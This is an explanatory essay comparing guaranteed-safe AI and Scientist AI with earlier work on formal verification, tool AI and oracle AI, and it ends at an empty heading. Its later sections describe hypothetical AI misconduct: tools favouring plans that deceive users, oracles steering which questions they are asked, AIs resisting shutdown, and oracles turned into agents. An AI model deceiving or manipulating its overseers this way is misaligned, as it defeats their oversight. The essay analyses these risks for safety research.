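# Guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI: new proposals, or a return to formal verification, tool AI and oracles?

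## What are guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI?

Guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI are two proposals for making very capable AI systems safe by design. Under guaranteed-safe AI, nobody would release an AI system, or act on its output, without a mathematical guarantee that it meets a stated safety requirement. Scientist AI would be a system that predicts and explains but pursues no goals. Both proposals took shape after 2022, but they resemble earlier work. Engineers have been proving properties of hardware and software since the 1980s, and well before 2015 people who worried about AI were discussing machines that would only answer questions or recommend actions. Critics raised serious objections to those earlier ideas, so it matters whether the newer proposals can answer the objections or merely repeat the ideas.

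Both proposals respond to the difficulty that developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which gave guaranteed-safe AI its name, describes two ways this can go wrong. The goal a developer writes down usually doesn't fully match what they intended, and the system may in any case learn a different goal from the intended one. The paper adds that these failures become more dangerous as systems improve, because the more intelligent party has the advantage in a conflict of interests.

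### A controller that comes with a proof

Suppose a robot carries boxes across a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, and they begin to act within 0.1 seconds of the controller's order. A robot with speed v, braking rate a and delay t travels at most vt + v²/2a before it stops, which at full speed is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres. If the controller orders braking whenever a pillar ahead is within 1.3 metres, the robot always stops at least 10 centimetres short. This calculation covers every combination of speed and distance, whereas ten thousand test runs without a crash could still miss the one combination that causes a crash.

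The rule "never hit a pillar" is a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable. The speeds, the delay and the braking rate make up a world model, a description of how actions lead to outcomes. A verifier checks the proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Guaranteed-safe AI combines these components and borrows heavily from formal verification, the practice of proving that a program or design meets a written requirement in every case the model covers. Even a correct proof does not apply outside those cases. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, for example, the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop and runs into the pillar.

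Dalrymple and colleagues want proof because testing can miss failures. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and that users got round its safety precautions within a day. A million miles of safe driving by an autonomous car suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a little generous to their proposal, because bridge builders could draw on a settled physics of loads and materials, and nobody has a comparable theory of the people and institutions an AI system would operate among.

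A proof in this sense is a chain of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a small, simple program can check it. Finding the proof is much harder, just as finding the two factors of 8,051 takes a search but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) rest much of their case on this point in *Provably safe systems*. An AI system that nobody understands or trusts could supply both a design and a proof, and its owners would need to trust only the checker. The checker does not test whether they wrote down the right requirement.

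### A forecaster that does not act

Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a statement is true, for almost any statement that is either true or false, much as a weather service gives a farmer the chance of rain but leaves decisions about the harvest to him. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the pioneers of deep learning. The trained part of the system, which later papers call the Predictor, returns the probabilities. Ordinary code around it, known as scaffolding, queries it repeatedly and acts on its outputs, and a guardrail blocks any answer or action whose estimated probability of harm is too high.

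Scientist AI is meant to differ from an agent, which chooses actions to bring about particular outcomes. Bengio and colleagues break agency into intelligence, affordances (what a system can do) and goal-directedness. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs has no such preference if it learns only from the pictures and their labels, but it acquires one if its programmers give one kind of answer double weight. Scientist AI is supposed to be intelligent, have no affordances except reporting probabilities, and have no goals.

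Two older designs have a very similar structure. An oracle AI can only answer questions. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the name "tool AI" to a system that works out and reports options but does not carry them out.

### Learning from prediction and learning from reward

Training by prediction means showing a system a fixed record and adjusting it to give a higher probability to what the record contains. Training by reward means letting the system act, scoring the results, and adjusting it towards whatever scored well.

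Suppose it rains on 70% of days that look like today. A common scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to what actually happened. The average penalty is 0.61 for a forecast of 70% and 0.76 for a forecast of 90%. No forecast has a lower average penalty than 70%, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. If the developers instead reward the forecaster for pleasing customers, it may learn to overstate the chance of sunshine. Even a reward for accuracy is risky when forecasts affect events, because predicting a bank run can cause one and so make the prediction accurate. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore require consequence-invariant training, which never rewards a model for the effects of its deployed answers.

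The difference is one of degree. One commenter on an online summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described a range from a system that takes many actions per second for years and learns from a company's stock price to one whose training score depends only on its outputs. Today's language models fall in between. Training a system to predict does not by itself keep it from having goals or lying. Language models first learn by predicting human text, and people have goals and sometimes lie, so a good imitation of people can include both.

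Scientist AI aims to estimate Bayesian posteriors, the probabilities that follow from starting assumptions once the data are in. The probability of a theory given the data is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by the probability of the data if the theory is true. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on how Scientist AI would fit among other safeguards, mentions a program that proposes to install a software patch. In an invented version of that case, there is a 90% chance that the patch is harmless and nightly backups fail 5% of the time, as before, and a 10% chance that it damages the backup system and they fail 80% of the time. If engineers install the patch on a test machine and the backup fails that night, the probability that the patch does damage rises to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

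A Bayesian forecast then averages over the theories instead of picking one. Suppose the operators will accept at most a 10% chance of a failed backup. Before the test, the average is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 12.5%, so the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that adopted the more likely theory would report 5% and allow the patch. Bengio and colleagues regard this kind of overconfidence as a common fault of ordinary training. Averaging is their remedy, but the posterior can still be wrong if the starting assumptions or the data are poor. For a realistic range of theories, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it.

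### From 2011 to 2026

The main dates are these.

- May and June 2011: Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argue by telephone and email about whether a powerful AI could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, thinks it an unlikely and unstable arrangement.
- 2012: Karnofsky develops the idea under the name "tool" in a post on the forum LessWrong. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analyse ways of controlling an oracle AI and find considerable problems even there.
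- January 2015: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI.
- September 2023: Tegmark and Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AI of human level and beyond.
- May 2024: Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, Tegmark, Omohundro and Bengio among them, define guaranteed-safe AI. They count an early version of Bengio's programme as a member of the family.
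- February 2025: Bengio and colleagues publish the plan for Scientist AI.
- June 2026: they follow it with a formal safety argument, including a theorem that bounds, under stated assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

Two reasons to take 2015 as the dividing line are the gap in the middle of that list and the entry of AI safety into mainstream machine learning that year. In 2011 Tallinn knew of only two to five research groups that took safety seriously, depending on how one counted. Karnofsky compared building safety tools then to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and now runs the AI company Anthropic, suspected that the concepts they were discussing would not apply at all to what actually happened.

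Four years later, AI safety research had support from prominent people in the AI field. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, reported more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories. They included the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, the president of the main American AI society, Microsoft's research director and all three founders of DeepMind. The count on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) has since passed 11,000. Within days of the letter, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots recorded Elon Musk's donation of $10 million for research grants on 15 January. Signing the letter took little effort, and it changed no technique, but after it people with proposals about AI safety could expect those who build the systems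 to consider and criticise them.

### Three tests of novelty

A proposal can resemble earlier work and still be new. To judge whether it is, it helps to ask separately whether its parts are the same, whether the reason for expecting safety is the same, and whether something unavailable before 2015 now answers an old objection.

Electric cars show why the questions need separate answers. Carmakers sold them in the 1890s and 1900s but lost the market to petrol cars, in large part because heavy lead-acid batteries gave them a short range. When electric cars returned a century later, they still used a battery to drive a motor, and their attractions were still quiet running and no exhaust. But lithium-ion cells, on sale from 1991, had dealt with the complaint about range, so the old verdict no longer held even though the idea wasn't new.

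Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis, is a closer precedent for guaranteed-safe AI. It is software that comes with a proof that it obeys the rules of the machine about to run it. Early applications proved only modest properties, such as never confusing one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro adopt the scheme and trace their own approach to a paper Omohundro wrote in 2013. They argue that machine learning can now find proofs too complex for people to create. By their account, an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath library in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6% two years later. Such systems may well provide what earlier work lacked, but finding more proofs does not by itself settle how to define "harm" in a specification.

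Scientist AI's claim to novelty rests mainly on the reason for expecting it to be safe. Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that their design was similar to earlier oracles. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that earlier work tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas they would train the system inside the box, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. That change does not remove the danger Tallinn warned of in 2011, that anyone could turn an oracle into a powerful agent by connecting it to a trivial "master" program that kept asking it what to do next. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this danger in 2025 and proposed having another copy of the Scientist AI screen the questions and answers, with security measures and law as further barriers.

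## What did researchers hope to prove about AI before 2015?

By 2015 people had proved a good deal about programs but almost nothing about AI systems. Some researchers wanted to prove things about an agent's plans, others about its goals, and others about the more capable systems it might one day build. They all took their idea of a proof from software. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces that idea to Alan Turing's 1949 paper *Checking a large routine*.

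### Proofs about programs

Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) gave such proofs their standard form. He wrote P {Q} R for the claim that if precondition P holds before program Q starts, postcondition R will hold when Q finishes. One of his examples divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It begins with r := x, which stores x as the remainder, and q := 0, which sets the quotient to zero. Hoare wanted to show that after these two lines, x = r + y × q for any whole numbers x and y.

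By his rule, for something to be true of a variable after a line gives it a new value, it must be true of that value before the line runs.

1. After the second line, x = r + y × q must hold. That line sets q to 0, so before it x = r + y × 0 must hold.
2. The first line sets r to x, so before it x = x + y × 0 must hold.
3. This is true of all numbers, so the two lines need no precondition.

The rest of the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q for as long as y is no larger than r. Each round leaves the sum unchanged, because (r − y) + y × (1 + q) = r + y × q. When the program stops, the equation still holds and r is smaller than y, as division requires. But if y is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 and never stops. Hoare's theorem is still true in that case, because it describes the result only if the program finishes. He listed this limitation among his reservations, and warned that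 proving programs would be hard even for very good programmers. He hoped that once people had proved the program, the compiler and the hardware correct, confidence would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

Hoare imagined programmers proving their own programs correct. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) worked out how a computer could safely accept a program from a stranger. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy listing the permitted operations and the conditions for each, and the stranger supplies a proof that the program obeys it. The owner's computer derives from the program itself a formula that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the policy. It then checks that the proof proves that formula, so a stranger can't get a program accepted by attaching a valid proof of something else. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the check fails or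 the altered program is also safe.

After the check, the program can run at full speed with no further supervision. Necula used the scheme for packet filters, which are small programs that run inside the core of an operating system and pick out network traffic. They ran about ten times faster than filters written in the usual supervised language. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, a later paper on the same scheme, the owner has to trust only the definition of safety and a small program that checks proofs. Necula doubted that proving whole programs this way would work for software of realistic size. He expected more from compilers that would produce proofs of simple properties while compiling.

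The first complete proof of a general-purpose operating-system kernel came forty years after Hoare's paper. A kernel is the part of the system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake there can undermine everything else. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that their kernel's C code can do only what its specification allows. The proof holds however the programs running on the kernel behave, even if they are malicious. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, facts that must hold before and after every operation, such as that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type.

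Trustworthy Systems wrote a 200,000-line proof for the seL4 kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and research. The proof work also exposed defects that ordinary testing had missed. Student projects and a port to another processor had turned up 16 defects before the main work on the last stage of the proof began, and that stage found another 144, mostly typos and misreadings of the specification.

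DARPA, the US military's research agency, then paid for a harder test. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, researchers rewrote the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Professional attackers had six weeks with each version and all its source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the results. (Kathleen Fisher later took charge of the British agency that funded guaranteed-safe AI.) At the start, the attackers could take control of the quadcopter in flight, but after the researchers had worked on it for 16 months, they could not get in. In the second phase, the researchers gave the attackers full control of an unverified section of the onboard computer that ran a camera program. The attackers destroyed the camera program during a flight but couldn't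 break out of their section, because seL4 kept it separate from the flight controls.

The researchers had proved fairly narrow things about the quadcopter: its software never misuses memory, it discards any message without valid credentials, and the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message. They assumed that the hardware worked and that nobody had physical access to it, and the proofs did not cover radio jamming. In the last phase they added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides all other software if the aircraft is about to leave a set area. This may be the most useful part of the programme for AI, because the geofence kept the helicopter inside its zone even when a camera arrived with hostile software already installed, and nobody had to prove anything about the camera.

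### Two objections to proving software

These results came after a long argument about whether verification could work at all. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, thought it was bound to fail, because mathematicians trust a theorem only after other people have read the proof, reworked it, generalised it and used it. De Millo and colleagues described American and Japanese topologists who announced contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find the error in either. Nobody would read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, they argued, so nobody would have good reason to believe it. They predicted that a verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a real program.

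seL4 proved that prediction wrong. People did not have to read the whole proof, because the team's software can export it for a small, independent program to check. Lamport's *Letter to the Editor* (1979) had already disputed the paper's conclusions, and in a later note on the letter he complained that it had set sensible engineering with no verification against a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

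Another objection from De Millo and colleagues has lasted better. Somebody has to turn an informal idea of what a program should do into a formal specification, and no proof can cover that translation. They add that real specifications are enormous and keep changing. The payroll of the French railways, for example, involved more than 3,000 rates of pay. Klein and colleagues accept that their proof does not show that the specification describes what users expect, but they reply that the specification is a third as long as the C code and easier to think about. Their experience with changes was mixed. Proving a small new feature took less than a week, but one large set of additions took about a third as much time as all their previous verification work.

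The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) raised a more basic objection in *Program verification*. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program causes events in a physical machine. Deduction alone cannot establish what the machine will do, so he concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was impossible even in theory.

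Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, answers that this refutes only the view that a proof makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 team still tests its kernel's speed, whether the interface is what people wanted, and the parts it assumed rather than proved. Errors in verified software tend to be in the parts nobody proved. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers. Those he found in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, were in an unverified section and in its description of the hardware. In six years of processor time, his tests found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

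Fetzer was right that every such proof is about a model. For ordinary software, the model is usually close to the real machine, because manufacturers build processors to match a written description. Streets, hospitals and people are not built that way, so his argument is much stronger against a proof about an AI system that acts among them.

### Proofs about plans and self-improvement

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried to build a safety rule into an AI agent in 1994. They called their paper *The First Law of Robotics*, after Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Their agents were "softbots", programs that carried out people's requests on computer networks. A softbot told to free disk space might delete files that nobody had backed up, so Weld and Etzioni gave users two kinds of instruction. "Dont-disturb" forbids the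 agent to make a given condition false, and "restore" lets it do so temporarily if it makes the condition true again by the end. The agent's planner compares each action's predicted effects with these instructions and repairs or rejects any plan that would break one.

Weld and Etzioni's guarantee applied to plans, and it held only if the agent's list of effects was complete and correct and nothing else changed the world in the meantime. The user had to name the conditions to protect, and Weld and Etzioni left open how to define harm in general. They also set aside the half of Asimov's law about inaction, so an agent under a dont-disturb instruction did not have to stop others from doing damage.

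Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted to prove that an AI's changes to itself were useful. His Gödel machine, which he described in 2003, is a program that works on a task while part of it searches for proofs about the whole program. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over its lifetime. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that making the change now gives more expected utility than continuing to search. The proof has to account for the possibility that further searching would find an even better rewrite. Schmidhuber could therefore show that, if the axioms are right, the machine never makes a change when waiting would give more expected utility.

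His theorem does not protect anyone else. If the reward counts boxes moved, a Gödel machine will make changes that provably help it move more boxes, even if they harm people in the warehouse. It also has to reject any improvement that it cannot prove is useful, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that there may be some.

### Proofs about goals and successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, cared most about goals. He expected an advanced AI to rewrite itself many times, so even a small risk of corrupting its goals in each rewrite would add up. If that risk were 0.1%, the goals would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites (0.999 to the power of 1,000). In an essay for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky noted that engineers combine their own insight with computer-checked proof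 when they design processor chips. An AI with both abilities might check each change to its own code so reliably that its goals stayed the same through a very long series of changes. Such checks would preserve bad goals as well as good ones, and he treated the choice of goals as a separate problem.

Steve Omohundro proposed proving limits on an AI's behaviour. In 2008 he had argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. From about 2012 he described a remedy called safe-AI scaffolding, named after the wooden frame that holds up a stone arch until the last stone is in place. People would first build deliberately weak systems and prove that these systems ran only on particular hardware, used no more than a fixed amount of resources and shut down under stated conditions. Those systems would then help people design more capable, slightly less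 restricted ones and prove that the new limits held.

The scaffolding is less demanding mathematically than Yudkowsky's plan, because a constraint such as a memory limit is far easier to write down than a good goal. But it would be hard on developers, who would have to wait for a proof at each stage while their competitors might not.

### The Löb obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, identified a central difficulty with the hope for successors. It is about agents that approve successors of the same kind, as one tile follows another across a floor. The warehouse robot, whose goal is never to hit a pillar, illustrates the difficulty. Suppose its controller takes an action only after proving, in some system of logic T, that the action is safe. Engineers offer to replace it with a controller that follows the same rule in the same logic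 but finds proofs faster. Should the old controller accept?

1. By its own rule, the old controller must first prove in T that handing over is safe.
2. It can read the new controller's code and prove that the new controller will take an action only if T contains a proof that the action is safe.
3. It can't work out in advance which actions those will be. If it could, it would hardly need a better controller.
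4. It therefore needs a general principle: if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
5. T cannot supply that principle. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when T can already prove P itself.

At step 2 the old controller establishes that proofs of safety will exist. But at step 5 it can't infer that an action is safe from the fact that a proof of its safety exists, so it has to check the actions one by one.

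Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's result that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". Make a new logic by adding to T the assumption that P is false. The new logic can then prove that T does not prove P. But if T does not prove P, adding "P is false" causes no contradiction, so the new logic has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. That means "P is false" contradicts T, and so T proves P. If T proved "if T proves P, then P" for every statement P, it would prove it for "0 = 1", and would therefore prove that 0 = 1.

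One way around this is to give the successor a weaker logic. T1 is T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true, T2 adds the same principle about T1, and so on. A controller that reasons in T100 can approve a successor that uses T99, which can approve one that uses T98, but after a hundred generations the controller is left with T and can't approve a successor this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that avoid this weakening, but each has drawbacks. MIRI researchers also described the opposite failure, in which an agent trusts its successors too much. For example, an agent that has to press a button on some day can conclude every morning that tomorrow's version will press it, and so never press it.

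Löb's theorem is an obstacle for a system that must use its own logic to justify trusting an open-ended reasoner at least as strong as itself. People can assume that the logic is sound instead of asking a machine to prove it, as the owner of a computer does with proof-carrying code, and they could do the same at every stage of Omohundro's scaffolding. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular braking program keeps a robot from hitting a pillar, as the calculation for the warehouse robot did. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect real AI systems to work by proving theorems about every action. They studied this simple case because nobody could say how self-trust should work even there.

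### What MIRI and the 2015 agenda asked of proofs

MIRI's interest in proof led some readers to think it expected to prove an AI safe beyond doubt. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, corrected this in an October 2013 post, writing that mathematical proofs improve security, safety and friendliness but don't guarantee them. He gave an example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that reading messages in his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number, and people called such systems "provably secure". The phrase is an overstatement, because a proof of this kind covers only certain attacks and depends on assumptions.

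Rabin's own system shows how. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by n. If n is 77, which is far too small for real use, an attacker can pick 9, square it to get 81, and find the remainder, 4. He then persuades the owner to decrypt 4. Both 2 and 9 have squares that leave remainder 4, so if the owner answers 2, the attacker subtracts it from 9 and gets 7, a factor of 77, which gives him the secret. Rabin's theorem is still true, because the attacker did factor n, though with the owner's help.

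Muehlhauser argued that a proof that an AI is "friendly" would likewise be only as good as its formal requirement and its assumptions. He still thought proofs were worth having, because they can raise confidence further than testing alone.

This view was fairly common by January 2015. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the research agenda that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter. They distinguished verification (did I build the system right?) from validity (did I build the right system?), and cited seL4 and HACMS as evidence that verification had advanced a lot. They suggested that developers could run AI on verified software, and might also verify the AI's own design if it consisted of separate parts whose guarantees could be combined.

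Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thought the main difference from ordinary software was that a programmer knows the machine, while a robot's designer knows its surroundings only in part, much as Fetzer's argument would suggest. They therefore proposed a more modest target, a proof that the system acts correctly given what it knows. By that standard, the warehouse robot could brake too late and still have acted correctly, if it had good reason to believe the floor was dry. They also raised the Löb obstacle again for systems that improve themselves, and said it was unclear whether or how anyone could overcome it.

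Researchers also worried about systems that learn. The available guarantees for these systems were statistical, and most applied to simple settings in which every example comes independently from the same source. Under those conditions, about 30,000 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. As with the million miles of safe driving, the figure means little once conditions change. Within a few years, learned components made up most of the AI systems that anyone wanted to verify.

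## What were tool AI and oracle AI, and why were they set aside?

Besides proof, another route to safe AI before 2015 was to build systems that would give people information and leave every action to them. Tool AI and oracle AI were the best-known designs of this kind. Between 2011 and 2016, some critics thought such systems would still be dangerous. Others thought they would be less useful than agents, or that people would build agents even if tools were safer. This last objection has been the hardest to answer, because no improvement to the design removes it.

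### Karnofsky's program

Karnofsky arrived at the idea of tool AI while evaluating a charity, the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). The institute worked on the problem of building "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose goals would be good for humanity. In May 2011 Karnofsky asked Tallinn, who valued the institute's work, why anyone would need to solve that problem. He argued that if a computer could work out the consequences of each possible action, its programmers could simply have it report them.

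Karnofsky and Tallinn argued about this by email for the next six weeks, and Karnofsky wrote the idea out as a program. In ordinary words, it goes like this:

1. Work out from the user's request how to score an outcome.
2. Take the next action from a list of all possible actions, and predict its outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score that outcome.
4. If the score is the highest so far, store the action.
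5. Go back to step 2 until the list runs out.
6. Report the stored action.

Suppose a driver asks for the quickest of three routes to the airport. At step 1 the program sets a scoring rule that subtracts one point for every minute of driving. It predicts 50 minutes for the motorway and stores that route with a score of −50. The coast road would take 65 minutes, so the program keeps the motorway. The road through the town centre would take 45, so the program stores that route instead and reports it. If the driver hates the town centre, he can rule it out and run the program again. Karnofsky had Google Maps in mind, and he wanted the report to name the best option, break the plan into parts and show what the program predicted at each stage.

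A programmer can turn this tool into an agent by changing only step 6, so that the computer carries out the stored action (in the example, driving the car) instead of reporting it.

Karnofsky expected the prediction step to come from working out how the human brain makes predictions and running the same method on better hardware. He thought existing people and computers could do everything else. When he asked Tallinn which step worried him, Tallinn chose prediction. He wanted to know what the system would do with a really hard question, such as whether a certain program would ever stop running, because it might take over more and more hardware to work out the answer. By the end of the exchange, Tallinn called the prediction step "a rug" that hid all the potential problems.

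Karnofsky replied that people often predict the results of actions without performing them, and that he could not see how a formula applied to fixed data would interfere with the world. That seems right for the program as he wrote it. But nobody had such a formula, and Tallinn was worried about the systems people might build for the same purpose.

Karnofsky thought a tool AI would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he worried more about a person taking over the world with it than about the program itself. He conceded that adding Tallinn's "master" program would probably be easy, but he doubted that people would want to. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person. Tallinn put the chance of a good outcome through tool AI below 10%, and probably below 1%. He thought it would require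 that the first human-level AI be a tool, that its calculations have no side effects, and that nobody use it to create another kind of AI.

### The replies Karnofsky expected

Karnofsky made the argument public in May 2012, in a long critique of the institute. In the part about tools, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he said that practically all software can run as a tool. IBM's Watson, for instance, competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its best answers with a score beside each. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to bring anything about.

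One of the three replies Karnofsky had already heard to this was that powerful AI would come from a program that rewrote its own code, and that such a program would end up as an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. Another reply was that a tool would have to act to collect data. He answered that it could work with the data it had, perhaps with a short list of safe ways to look things up, and recommend any further collection to its users.

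The remaining reply was that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky largely accepted this. He said that anyone so reckless would also ignore research on Friendly AI, so the right response was to use security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair criticism of the institute's research, but it does little to defend tool AI. If people are going to build agents anyway, a safer design won't protect anyone unless something also stops them.

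### Plans that nobody can check

Yudkowsky answered for the institute in June 2012. His main complaint was that Karnofsky's program sounded simple only because its steps were written in English, and that each step hid an unsolved problem. He did not repeat Tallinn's warning about the master program.

Listing all possible actions is usually impractical. A plan with 20 steps and 10 options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. A real planner has to search selectively, so its answer depends on which plans it reaches as well as on how it scores them. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube as an illustration. Anyone can predict the result of a series of turns, yet it took researchers 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20. They did it by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new programs.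 To do better than people at such problems, a planner would have to do its own research, rather than just run a brain's method of prediction on faster hardware.

Yudkowsky also criticized the report at step 6. This objection matters more for safety, because Karnofsky relied on users to read the report and reject bad plans. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would supposedly cure cancer, users would have to trust it. In the comments under the reply, Karnofsky said that programmers had always managed to build displays that let people understand what software was doing. Yudkowsky pointed to the winner of the million-dollar Netflix Prize, a blend of 107 algorithms, and doubted that anyone could easily explain why it recommended a film. Karnofsky suspected that its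 makers could. Neither had checked, but the neural networks that soon came to dominate the field are much closer to Yudkowsky's description.

Stuart Armstrong, who had just finished a paper on oracles with Sandberg and Bostrom, thought the tool's report was almost the whole problem. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) imagined asking a tool to prevent human suffering. If it offered a choice between killing everyone and curing all diseases, people would choose the cures. But a real plan would be a list of instructions to fund one laboratory, email a certain politician and run a particular piece of code, and users would depend on the tool's summary to learn that the plan would kill everyone.

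Armstrong went further and argued that the tool would favour plans that deceive people. A plan that users abandon halfway doesn't achieve its goal, so the best-scoring plans would be ones that nobody wanted to stop until it was too late.

Whether he was right depends on what the tool scores. *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a set of notes from an online reading group, distinguishes between searching for a plan that would work if people followed it and searching for words that would have a good effect if people read them. Suppose a blunt plan would bring 100 units of benefit if followed, but only 10% of the users who read it would follow it, while a flattering plan would bring 60 units and 90% would follow it. If the tool scores each plan as if users will follow it, the blunt plan scores higher, 100 to 60. If it scores the expected effect of showing users the plan, the flattering plan scores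 higher, 54 to 10, and the tool has begun to select for persuasion.

Karnofsky's program scores the outcome of the action, not the outcome of the report, so Armstrong's argument about deception does not apply to the program as written. It would apply as soon as developers started rewarding plans that users understood or approved of, which is the obvious response if users complain that they can't follow the reports. Armstrong's point about the summary holds either way. If a plan has a terrible side effect that nobody thought to include in the score, the program has no mechanism for bringing it to the user's attention, even though it doesn't hide it.

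These are good safety objections, but they apply at least as strongly to agents. An agent that plans badly acts on its plan without first showing anyone a summary. Armstrong himself concluded that a tool would be slightly safer than an agent.

### The oracle in its box

Armstrong preferred oracles. The name came from Bostrom, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. The main analysis of oracles is *Thinking inside the box*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in June 2012. It deals with an oracle that is far more capable than people and may have flawed goals.

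Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered several precautions. The most obvious is boxing, which means physically isolating the machine. They also discussed how to measure its accuracy, which questions are safe to ask, and how to protect the staff from being manipulated. Another precaution, utility indifference, sets the oracle's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a particular event. They concluded that an oracle might well be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

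Much of the remaining danger comes from the answers. However well its owners confine it, an oracle has to tell people things to be useful, and what it tells them affects what they do. It could exploit this without any ill will. Suppose its goal is to maximize the share of questions it answers correctly, and it gets 99% of easy questions right but only 60% of hard ones. If its owners ask equal numbers of each, it scores about 80%. If its answers lead them to ask nine easy questions for every hard one, it scores about 95%. Bostrom later listed this kind of influence among the problems with oracles, along with the possibility that an oracle would change the world to make it easier to predict.

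An oracle has this incentive only if its goal extends beyond the question it is answering. In 2017 Armstrong tried to remove the incentive with a design that chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it. Karnofsky made the more basic objection that the literature on oracles assumed an agent trapped in a box and never considered a system without goals.

Yudkowsky had in fact considered one in his essay *Dreams of Friendliness*. He argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to learn and pick good answers out of a vast number of possible ones. Karnofsky quoted this argument in 2012 and found it vague, with some justification. Google Maps picks a good route out of a vast number without having any aims outside the map. Yudkowsky's argument also needs a reason why a search for answers would start to affect anything besides the answers.

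### Searches that turn into agents

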